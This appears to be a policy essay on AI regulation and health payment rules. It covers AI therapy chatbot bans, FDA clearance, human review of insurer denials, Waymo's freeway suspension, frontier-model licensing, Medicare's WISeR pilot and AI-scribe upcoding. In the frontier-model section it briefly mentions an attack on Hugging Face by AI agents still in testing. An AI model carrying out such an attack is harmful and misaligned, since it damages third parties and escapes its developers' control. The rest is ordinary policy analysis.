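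The ban also excludes software that works. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a purpose-built chatbot to about half of 210 adults and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by an average of 51%, far more than among those on the waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations for safety, and they did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, but a waiting list is the realistic comparison for someone who can't get a therapist. A licensing agency could consider such a trial, whereas the Illinois act bans the software regardless of the results.

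Other states have chosen narrower rules. The table is based on *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker.

| State | Main rule | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy | $10,000 |
| Nevada | A provider may not present its AI as a therapist or program it specifically to provide professional mental health care | $15,000 |
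| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Chatbots are lawful if they disclose that they are AI, and their makers may not sell what users type | $2,500 |

Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws like Illinois's in June 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado and Maine, and counts Tennessee, whose law restricts only what companies claim. California's legislature also passed a ban, but the governor vetoed it. According to *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026), the legislator who wrote the bill had wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy itself.

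### What an FDA licence tests

The FDA judges one product at a time, for one stated purpose. To get software that reads scans through the 510(k) route, a developer typically tests it on stored scans with known diagnoses. The developer measures sensitivity, the share of tumours the software finds, and specificity, the share of healthy scans it correctly clears. For some products, the developer also has radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. Clearance covers only the stated purpose, so software cleared to help radiologists is not thereby cleared to replace them.

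These tests leave a lot out. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices that the FDA had authorized and found that 126 had reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected in the past. Such a study can't show whether radiologists grow careless once they have the software, or whether patients live longer. It also may not show how the software performs at other hospitals. If the software finds 95% of tumours in the test scans but only 85% on another hospital's older machines, that hospital will miss 10 more tumours for every 100 patients who have one.

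Developers also keep changing their software. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future updates in advance, so developers who follow the plan need no new review. Problems can still surface soon after authorization. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

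The review still has value. The FDA's holds on scan-reading software suggest that developers often submit inadequate tests, and without a licence requirement their products could have gone straight to hospitals. But a licence to sell is weak evidence that a tool helps patients.

Much medical software needs no licence. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors, provided that the doctor can check the basis for the advice. The FDA also doesn't review the software that insurers use to decide what to cover, although KFF reports that some people want it to.

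### A human must make the denial

States have mostly dealt with insurers' software by requiring a human to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using AI as the sole means of denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), only a licensed physician or other provider competent in the clinical issues may make the final decision. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history, and the insurer must periodically review its accuracy and let the state inspect the software.

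Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. Summaries of these laws disagree. The Kansas researchers read Texas's law as limiting AI to administrative support and fraud detection, while the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes it as forbidding denials without human oversight. Most of the laws restrict denials but let software approve requests. That makes sense, because a wrong denial may deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

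Two California agencies enforce SB 1120, one for managed care plans and one for other insurers, and a plan that wilfully breaks it commits a crime. Texas's insurance commissioner can audit a reviewer's software at any time. But federal law prevents states from regulating employers' self-funded plans, which, KFF notes, cover most workers with insurance through their job. For Medicare Advantage plans, a separate federal rule has required a health professional to review medical necessity denials since 2024.

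There is little public evidence on compliance. In a survey published in 2025, 68% of companies selling individual health insurance said they were using AI to approve prior authorization requests or exploring doing so, but only 12% said the same about denying them. Executives of Cigna and UnitedHealth have told Congress that AI doesn't drive denials, according to PYMNTS's *States, Feds Clash Over Limiting Health Insurers’ Use of AI* (2026). If the executives are right, the laws forbid something that insurers rarely do, but a survey that relies on insurers' own answers is unlikely to show if they are wrong.

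A bigger weakness, which Daniel Schwarcz has pointed out, is that many of the laws don't specify how thorough the human review must be. If software recommends 100,000 denials a year and a doctor spends ten minutes on each, the insurer needs about 16,700 hours of doctors' time, or more than eight full-time doctors. At ten seconds each, it needs 278 hours. In both cases, a licensed doctor has signed every denial. Reporters have found insurers' doctors approving machine denials in seconds. A regulator could learn more about how thorough the reviews are by slipping some plainly wrong denials into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

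### How fast a permit can act

California licenses driverless cars in stages. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must log 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The DMV can also change a permit later.

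On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days after the first incident, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every market, although the DMV has no power outside California.

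Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction zone and its cars hit nothing, so there was no injury to sue over and no crash for an insurer to pay for. A lawsuit would have had to wait until a car hit a road worker.

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had, as reported in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Independent researchers reached a similar result, which also fits the insurance claims data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

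An average can still hide a specific fault. The independent study's data end in 2024, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Construction closures make up a tiny part of Waymo's mileage, so its cars could handle them badly and still have an excellent overall record. The cars also share their software, so they can repeat a mistake that the next human driver might avoid, and three of them misread a closure in the same way. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the software changes constantly, so old mileage may be a poor guide to how today's car drives.

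The order could lead to more crashes if passengers switch to human drivers. The independent study found 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. At those rates, every million miles shifted to human drivers would add almost three crashes, though the figure for freeways may differ. The DMV limited any increase by leaving in place Waymo's permit for surface streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week.

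The DMV had less success in deciding when Waymo should return. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that similar incidents had led to a freeway restriction in May, and that in June Waymo told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed service from late July, but the incursions continued. This time Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

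### Objections to deciding in advance

Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they can become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). *From Principles to Rules* recommends starting with principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, having regulators watch closely how developers comply, and writing more detailed rules as knowledge improves. This requires regulators with more expertise than most now have. A simpler safeguard for a ban would be an expiry date, which would force legislators to look at new evidence like the chatbot trial.

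Legal definitions can be too broad or too narrow. The lawyers Sherer and Joseph (2025), in *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery*, say the Illinois act "casts a wide net". Its ban on detecting mental states could stop a therapist from using software that flags suicidal language in a client's messages. Its list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician", which, read literally, excludes psychiatrists. A law like Tennessee's, which targets only false claims, avoids these problems but doesn't cover a bad chatbot that is advertised honestly.

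A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, but describes Waymo as the only one with a deployment permit. That may be because the technology is hard, and one former rival, Cruise, had driverless permits but lost them. The FDA's record is more reassuring, since 740 manufacturers hold authorizations for AI devices. Under 510(k), a newcomer can compare its product with a competitor's, so each clearance makes the next one easier. A licence for frontier models would probably favour incumbents more. Anthropic could easily afford $10 million for safety tests, but that bill would ruin a start-up unless the law exempted small developers.

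People may also turn to tools that the ban doesn't cover. If Ash's users in Illinois switched to general chatbots, the law moved them from a product built for therapy to one that wasn't. Supporters can reply that a ban still stops companies from profiting by calling software a therapist, and that other laws can cover general chatbots. Moen counts 12 laws in 11 states that require companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The better policy here may be a narrow ban on calling software a therapist, combined with safety duties for every chatbot that people confide in.

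### Licences for frontier models

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in 2023 to create an agency to license the most powerful models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) discussed how licensing might work. Developers would assess a model for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders examine it, and release it only if the risks were acceptable. A regulator could require a licence to deploy such a model or, more strictly, to develop it.

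The attack on Hugging Face shows why it matters whether AI systems need a licence before development or only before deployment. The agents responsible were still in testing, so a deployment licence would have come too late. But a development licence is harder to design, because the regulator must judge a system that doesn't exist yet.

Weil's main argument against relying on regulators was that nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. Licensing partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. The FDA, for example, can reject a drug without knowing how to make a better one. But if no developer can prove that its model is safe, the licensing requirement amounts to a ban, and the licensing agency will face enormous pressure to lower the standard.

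No American state has gone that far. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) says a July law in Illinois forces the largest companies to prove their systems safe before release. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the law follows similar ones in California (SB 53) and New York. Neither of those earlier laws makes a developer wait for an agency's permission.

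The European Union's AI Act combines bans with rules closer to licensing. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of uses, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies that violate a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits or pricing health insurance, the Act requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. Developers can assess most of these systems themselves, but AI in many medical devices needs approval from an outside body.

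The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators had already settled what developers must prove, but the technical standards for testing it were still unfinished.

### The federal order against state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and proposed withholding some federal funds from states with burdensome ones. The order can't override a state law by itself. Congress generally holds that power, and it had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation earlier that year. The administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws but keep those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Laws on AI therapy and insurance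 denials could plausibly count as consumer protection.

States have kept passing AI laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported six months after Trump's order that some states were regulating AI more, and Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont enacted new laws that summer. The National Health Law Program had warned that states might weaken their own rules to avoid a fight. Colorado may be an example. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the state's broad AI law, and in May Colorado replaced that law with a narrower one. Colorado had delayed the original law before Trump signed the order, so federal pressure was probably not the only reason.

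## Whether payment conditions remove waste or needed care

A ban specifies the conduct it prohibits, but a reimbursement condition makes payment harder to get, and nobody chooses in advance which services doctors and patients will stop requesting as a result. Supporters of prior authorization expect these to be mostly services that do little good. Critics expect doctors to give up seeking approval for some patients who need treatment, because the paperwork for those patients takes as long as it does for anyone else.

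Payment conditions can save money by removing waste or by refusing useful care, so savings alone don't show which happened. A better test is to compare similar patients who faced different payment rules and check what happened to those who went without care. Economists have done this for prescription drugs, ambulance rides and hospital stays in Medicare.

### Prescription drugs

Medicare covers most drugs through private plans, and each plan decides which drugs need prior authorization. Simply comparing plans would be misleading, because people who take a restricted drug may choose a plan that doesn't restrict it. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying people on low incomes whose plan had closed or become too expensive for their subsidy. Medicare assigned them a new plan at random unless they picked one themselves, and 91%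 ended up in the assigned plan. Their drugs cost them almost nothing, so price had little effect on what they took. The paper compares people in the same region and year whose plans, by chance, did or didn't require approval for a given drug.

The prior authorization requirement reduced the number of people taking a drug by 26.9%. A drop that large is evidence that prior authorization matters even if insurers approve most requests. It can reduce use without any denials, because some doctors never send the request. The researchers suggest that some patients learn at the pharmacy that a drug needs approval and don't go back to the doctor about it.

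About half of the people who missed out on a restricted drug took another drug in the same class, and the rest took none from that class. The substitutes were so much cheaper that they offset only 13.5% of the savings.

To judge whether this was a good trade, the paper compares three quantities:

net benefit = spending saved − value of the drugs to the patients who lost them − paperwork

The restrictions saved about $96 per person per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, and the paperwork cost about $10. The value of the drugs that patients went without is much harder to estimate, because these patients paid almost nothing for their drugs. The researchers inferred it from how other people's drug use rose when they joined the low-income programme and their costs fell.

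If prior authorization screened out exactly the patients who valued the drugs least, the loss was about $56 per person and the policy had a net gain of $30. If it screened patients out at random, the loss was about $207 and the policy had a net loss of $121. The $30 gain depends on counting the full $96 saving, although much of it is money that a drug company no longer receives. Counting only the economic cost of raising that money in taxes reduces the saving to between $28 and $48, less than the $56 loss. The researchers consider this measure too pessimistic because it treats the drugs as free to make.

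Some evidence suggests the screening was better than random. The requirement had less effect on drug classes with large known benefits, such as heart drugs and antidepressants, and on people already taking the drug. Sicker patients were also more likely to switch to a substitute. Among people with five or more chronic conditions, 79% of the lost use moved to another drug in the same class, compared with 38% among people with none.

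The effect on health is unclear. The central estimate was a 3% fall in deaths, but the data were consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 14% rise. Brot and colleagues also found that the savings depended on which drugs the plans restricted. Plans usually restricted expensive drugs with few users, and extending prior authorization to every drug would have cost more in paperwork than it saved.

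### Ambulance rides to dialysis

People with kidney failure usually go to a clinic three times a week for dialysis, which cleans their blood. Medicare pays for an ambulance only when a patient has no other safe way to travel. For years it enforced this rule loosely, and some companies billed Medicare for driving people who could have gone by car. Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency ambulance rides for dialysis patients.

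The government tried two remedies. Prosecutors and whistleblowers brought 69 criminal and civil cases over the rides. Medicare also began requiring prior authorization for repeated rides, in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina from December 2014, and in five more states and Washington, DC, from 2016. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of the lawsuits and the requirement, which reached different places at different times. Prior authorization cut Medicare's payments for the rides by about 68% over the next two years. The first criminal case in a court district cut them by about 19%, and the first civil case made no clear difference.

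Shavell's model of liability helps explain the gap. Eliason and colleagues point to the same weaknesses he did: the companies had limited assets to lose, and the government was unlikely to catch them. An indictment nearly ended Medicare's payments to the accused company, but most of its competitors carried on. Prior authorization took away the money, and the number of companies offering the rides fell by about a quarter. But fraud was illegal everywhere throughout the period, so the study measures the effect of an extra lawsuit rather than of having a law against fraud.

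Patients kept going to dialysis. The researchers could rule out a fall of 0.6% or more in monthly sessions, and they found no rise in hospital stays or deaths. The same was true of patients who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the change, the group with the most to lose. Patients who still rode by ambulance afterwards were sicker on average, as one would expect if the requirement had mainly stopped rides for people who didn't need an ambulance.

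This is strong evidence that a payer can remove waste without harming patients' health, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. It is fairly easy to judge whether someone can sit in a car, and many of the claims were dishonest. Patients who lost the ambulance also still got dialysis, because Medicare was refusing to pay only for transport, while most prior authorization concerns the treatment itself.

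### Hospital audits on commission

Medicare's hospital audits are a closer precedent for WISeR, because the auditors earned a share of the money they recovered. Medicare's fixed payments can make a short, unnecessary stay very profitable for the hospital. In 2011 Medicare began letting four private firms look for such stays. A firm's algorithm flagged a suspicious claim, a nurse or billing specialist usually read the records, and the hospital had to repay Medicare if the stay was unnecessary. The firm received 9% to 12.5% of what it recovered after appeals.

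Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of a boundary between two auditors' territories. An increase of one percentage point in the share of admissions audited reduced admissions by 2%. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for each dollar it spent on the audits. About 90% of the saving came from patients whom hospitals no longer admitted, and the rest came from repayments.

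For every $1,000 Medicare saved, hospitals spent roughly $200 more on administration. Most of that was a one-time increase when the audits expanded. Some hospitals bought software that compares a patient's records with the payer's rules and advises doctors on whether an admission is medically necessary.

To find out whether the missing admissions had been needed, Shi used a later rule, in force from 2013, that barred auditors from challenging a stay as unnecessary if the patient's time in the hospital ran past two midnights. A patient who arrives in the emergency department at 11 p.m. reaches the second midnight after 25 hours, while one who arrives at 1 a.m. reaches it after 47. The second patient's stay is therefore more likely to be open to audit, for a reason unrelated to the illness.

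In Florida, hospitals responded by admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. Admissions fell by as much as 25% for patients of middling severity, for whom the decision was presumably hardest. Yet these patients were no more likely to come back to a Florida hospital within 30 days. This suggests that many of the admissions had been unnecessary, but return visits are a crude measure of health, because the records didn't show who died after leaving or who stayed at home in pain.

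Every patient in that comparison had at least reached an emergency department. When an auditor wrongly rejected a past stay, the patient had already received the care and the hospital lost the money. Prior authorization puts the risk of a wrong denial on the patient, who may not get the treatment at all.

### How WISeR works

CMS plans to run the WISeR pilot in six states until the end of 2031, and each state has its own technology vendor. *the healthtech policy opening* lists the vendors as Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix in Washington.

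The pilot covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, fusion of the neck bones, implanted nerve stimulators, devices for incontinence, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Some published counts put the number of services at 13 to 15, while another puts it at 41. The smaller figures probably differ because CMS postponed two of the planned services, deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation on the lower spine. The figure of 41 seems to come from counting narrower procedures within each kind of service.

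CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives doctors a choice. They can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the claim held for review. The review then runs as follows:

1. If the doctor asks first, the vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.
2. Software may help with the review, but a qualified clinician must confirm every refusal.
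3. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.
4. If she treats the patient despite the refusal, Medicare denies the claim, and she can then appeal.
5. If she never asked for approval, she has 45 days to send the records once the vendor requests them, and the vendor has three days to decide after they arrive.

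A formal appeal is possible only after treatment, when there is a claim to appeal. A patient who goes without the procedure can get the refusal reversed only if her doctor resubmits the request.

WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers. The vendor is supposed to apply the existing criteria, though it may also refuse a request because the paperwork is inadequate. As with the state laws on insurers' software, much depends on how carefully the clinician reads the file, and the guide sets no minimum time for this review.

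The pilot is small compared with the waste it was meant to address. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024 on the services planned for the pilot, including $10.3 billion on skin substitutes. The main cause was price, as the average payment for a skin substitute treatment rose from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Reviewing whether patients need a product doesn't lower its price. On the day WISeR began, Medicare also replaced the old prices with a flat national rate, which CMS expects to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%.

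That leaves about $2 billion a year of other services. The six states have about a fifth of the patients, so their share is probably around $400 million. If WISeR cut that spending by 20%, it would save about $80 million a year before paying the vendors, while the price change should save around $9 billion. A payer can remove waste that lies in the price without turning any patient away.

### What a vendor earns from a wrongful denial

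CMS pays a vendor nothing for approving a request. For a refusal that is not overturned, the vendor can earn 25% of the average amount Medicare would have spent on the service in that area, which is at least twice the hospital auditors' share. CMS then reduces the fee to reflect claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already refusing in 2025, and adjusts it for the vendor's quality score.

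Suppose a patient qualifies for a procedure and the vendor refuses it anyway. Let s be the vendor's share, c the cost of the procedure, a the chance that the doctor challenges the refusal, and r the chance that the challenge succeeds. Before CMS's adjustments, the vendor's expected fee is:

s × c × (1 − a × r)

If the procedure costs $1,000, the doctor has a 10% chance of challenging the refusal, and a challenge has an 80% chance of succeeding, then the refusal has an 8% chance of being overturned. The vendor can therefore expect $230 out of a possible $250. These percentages are illustrative, though they resemble the pattern in Medicare Advantage, where doctors and patients appeal few denials but win most of their appeals.

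The table assumes that a clinician's review adds $50 to the vendor's cost for a refusal and that each challenge costs the vendor $100 to handle. All the figures except the 25% share are illustrative.

| Chance that the doctor challenges | Expected fee from a wrongful refusal | Left after the vendor's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $230 | $170 |
| 50% | $150 | $50 |
| 90% | $70 | −$70 |

On these assumptions, wrongful refusals are profitable for the vendor unless doctors challenge at least two-thirds of them. Unlimited resubmissions make a challenge easier, but the doctor's staff still have to find the time. The vendor loses its fee if the doctor resubmits within 120 days of the refusal and the vendor then approves the request. A later request counts as a new one, so the vendor keeps the first fee even if it approves.

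The incentive also grows with the price. Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a nerve stimulator service in 2024, and a quarter of that is $4,300. The doctor and the patient have more reason to fight over an implant than over an injection, but the vendor does too.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards against improper refusals. A vendor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times it refuses, and must bear the cost of every resubmission. CMS can take back the payment after a successful appeal. It also audits decisions, pays inaccurate or slow vendors less, and can remove a vendor from the pilot.

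The quality adjustment could be the most powerful of these, because it applies to all of a vendor's fees for the quarter. Suppose a vendor has earned $500,000 from 2,000 refusals. If its wrongful refusals lowered its quality score enough to cut its fees by 5%, it would lose $25,000, about what it could expect to earn from 109 wrongful refusals at $230 each. A vendor that expected CMS to catch its mistakes would have good reason to avoid them. But if CMS checked only a few files, or if reviewers often disagreed about whether a patient qualified, the vendor could refuse doubtful cases at little risk.

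Vendors may also exempt reliable doctors from review, and CMS limits how strict their criteria can be. A doctor qualifies if she has submitted at least 10 requests and had at least 90% of them approved, unless Medicare's fraud investigators object. A vendor earns nothing from an exempt doctor, but it also avoids the cost of reviewing her requests, so it gains from keeping her just below 90% only if its fees for refusals exceed that cost. Suppose she sends 100 requests a year, each review costs $30, and the vendor earns at most $250 per refusal. Refusing 11 requests, just enough to keep her below 90%, would earn the vendor at most $2,750, while the reviews would cost $3,000, so it would do better by exempting her. If the procedures cost several times as much, the fees would exceed the cost of the reviews.

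Finally, a vendor earns nothing when a doctor stops requesting a service. In Shi's study, that kind of deterrence produced about 90% of the savings. If the same happens under WISeR, Medicare will pay no fee on most of the savings, but vendors will have little financial reason to teach doctors which requests to avoid. CMS therefore requires vendors to publish the clinical criteria, offer training, and suggest suitable alternatives when they refuse a request.

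### The first six months

WISeR started before everything was ready. CMS revised the payment method nine days before the launch, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gave January 5, four days after the launch, as the target for opening the vendors' online portals. Within weeks, according to KFF, hospitals and doctors were complaining of poor communication and burdensome paperwork. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that doctors also complained about the AI platforms not responding properly to their requests.

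Some of the delay came from the program's design. Medicare's claims system has to create a tracking number for each request, which can take 24 to 36 hours of the three days a vendor has to answer. Until April, the rules also had no provision for approving part of a request. CMS then told vendors to approve the procedures on a form that the patient qualified for and refuse the others.

In October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first independent estimate of WISeR's effects, by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 to June 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid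 injections for back pain than trends elsewhere would have predicted, and that use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower.

The raw figures, which Levin-Scherz reproduces, show where the difference came from:

| Service | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but not yet included | −2% | +5% |

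The services in the last row faced no new review, so they serve as a check. They also did slightly worse in the pilot states than elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. The review therefore probably caused most of the drop in the other rows, though something else in those states may have contributed a little.

The effect on the patients under review may be larger than 15% or 20%. Levin-Scherz notes that the records are not limited to people with Medicare, and WISeR applies only to people in traditional Medicare. If that group received half of the injections and nobody else's care changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall within the group.

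The gap between the pilot states and the rest of the country narrowed in the second three months, for at least three possible reasons. Doctors may have learned what the vendors wanted to see and started getting the same patients approved. If so, WISeR would mostly add paperwork, as Barnett worries. Patients whose injections were delayed in the winter may have had them in the spring, so part of the early drop may have been delayed care rather than refused care. Or the vendors may have fixed their portals. The data end in June, before the first exemptions for reliable doctors took effect in July. Those exemptions could narrow the gap further.

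Neprash says they can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The earlier studies suggest different answers. A steroid injection resembles a restricted drug more than an ambulance ride, since a patient who is refused loses the treatment itself. But Levin-Scherz considers all the services on the list low-value in general, while accepting that some patients might benefit from them. If he is right, even fairly careless screening would remove more waste than needed care. It would still harm the patients who would have benefited, and the average effect on health could be too small to reveal that harm.

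The vendors' own records can't settle the question either. An auditor can check whether a vendor was right to refuse a request, but there is no file to check if the doctor never sent one. In the drug study, a large share of the people who went without probably did so because nobody sent a request.

CMS plans to compare the pilot states with a matched group, and its evaluation will also count any substitute services patients receive. A patient who can't get an injection, for example, may turn to stronger painkillers or surgery, which could cost more and do more harm. The agency also intends to survey patients and doctors, but when it presented the plan, it was still only "exploring" whether to include broad clinical outcomes.

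In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to forbid spending on the WISeR pilot or any later test of prior authorization in traditional Medicare, but the spending law signed in February 2026 left the ban out. In November 2026 a House Democratic task force on health care costs recommended ending the pilot. CMS has said it may add services to the pilot in future years.

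## How payers, providers and vendors game payment rules

A payer rarely sees the patient, so it pays based on records that others write, such as a diagnosis code, an authorization form or a score for how well a patient can walk. People who want to be paid more, or to pay less, can therefore work on the record instead of the care. Suppose a clinic spends $20,000 a year on software that makes its notes fuller, and the fuller notes raise its average payment by $3 a visit. At 10,000 visits a year, the clinic nets $10,000, even if no patient gets different treatment.

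Coding an illness that the patient never had is fraud, as *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) points out. But Medicare pays more for a diabetic patient who also has heart failure, and a doctor who used to leave the heart failure out of her notes may legally start including it. Researchers can seldom tell from payment data alone which of the two has happened, so they often use the term "coding intensity", which covers both.

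### Upcoding in Medicare Advantage

Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members. It multiplies a base sum by each member's risk score, which depends largely on the diagnoses doctors record. If the base is $12,000 a year, a plan receives $15,600 for a member with a score of 1.3. Traditional Medicare usually pays doctors nothing more for recording an extra diagnosis.

High scores don't prove that a plan upcodes, because its members may be sicker. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by tracking the average score of everyone on Medicare in an area as more of them moved into private plans. Suppose 1,000 people have an average score of 1.00 and half of them switch. Switching doesn't make anybody sicker, so the area's average should stay at 1.00. If it rises to 1.05, the plans have raised their members' scores by about 10%. Geruso and Layton estimated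 that scores in private plans were 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The highest came from insurers most closely integrated with doctors, according to UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion Annually*.

The cost has grown with the programme. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare payment advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans in 2025. Hospitals have an interest in publicising that estimate because insurers accuse them of upcoding too. The hospitals reply that insurers describe their members as sick when Medicare is paying and as healthy when a hospital sends the insurer a bill.

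### What AI scribes do to the bill

Doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels of complexity, and the note has to support the level. AI scribes listen to the visit and draft that note. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) reports that vendors first sold them as a way to reduce doctors' evening work, but now also sell them as a way to raise revenue. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, attribute this partly to competition. Once one company offered doctors a basic scribe for free, its rivals needed another selling point, and notes that justify a higher bill were an obvious one.

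The most careful estimate comes from the University of California San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who didn't, over 1.2 million visits. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units, the points Medicare uses to calculate a doctor's fee. This 5.8% increase was worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's rates. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims.

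Adopters also saw about 0.8 more patients a week. If a visit is worth roughly two units, the extra visits account for most of the gain, though the estimate of extra visits is imprecise. The amount billed per visit rose by only 0.04 units. The study couldn't establish whether that rise came from more care, more accurate notes or upcoding.

A second academic network found a much larger effect. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) estimate that access to a scribe raised billed output by about 20% per physician. Each month doctors fitted in five or six more visits and billed about three more at the top two levels. They conclude that the gains reflect care actually delivered, because a scribe captures each visit more completely. That reasoning is weak, because more complete notes on unchanged visits are how coding intensity rises. The paper's figures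 are better support for the conclusion. If about half of these doctors' visits were already billed at the top two levels, three more among five or six extra visits would not shift the mix.

Counts of diagnoses per visit avoid this problem, since seeing more patients doesn't affect them. Dai and colleagues cite an oncology practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit after it began using scribes, and a Virginia health system that reported 14% more of the diagnoses that raise risk scores. So scribes seem to make patients look sicker in their records. How much that has added to spending is still unclear. PHTI's director told Axios in April that good data for 2025 didn't exist yet.

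Insurers have tried to measure the effect in hospitals. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) searched Blue Cross Blue Shield claims for diagnoses that had become more common without a matching rise in treatment, and found one, anaemia from blood loss, in maternity wards. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, the share of maternity stays coded with it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in three years, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. At other hospitals, the share coded with anaemia stayed at about 8%. The hospitals with the fastest growth in the diagnosis had started at half that rate, so part of their rise could be catching up, but they finished well above the others.

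Transfusions are an imperfect check because milder anaemia doesn't need one. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with especially fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is good evidence of upcoding, but it covers only one outlier, and insurers have a financial interest in finding upcoding.

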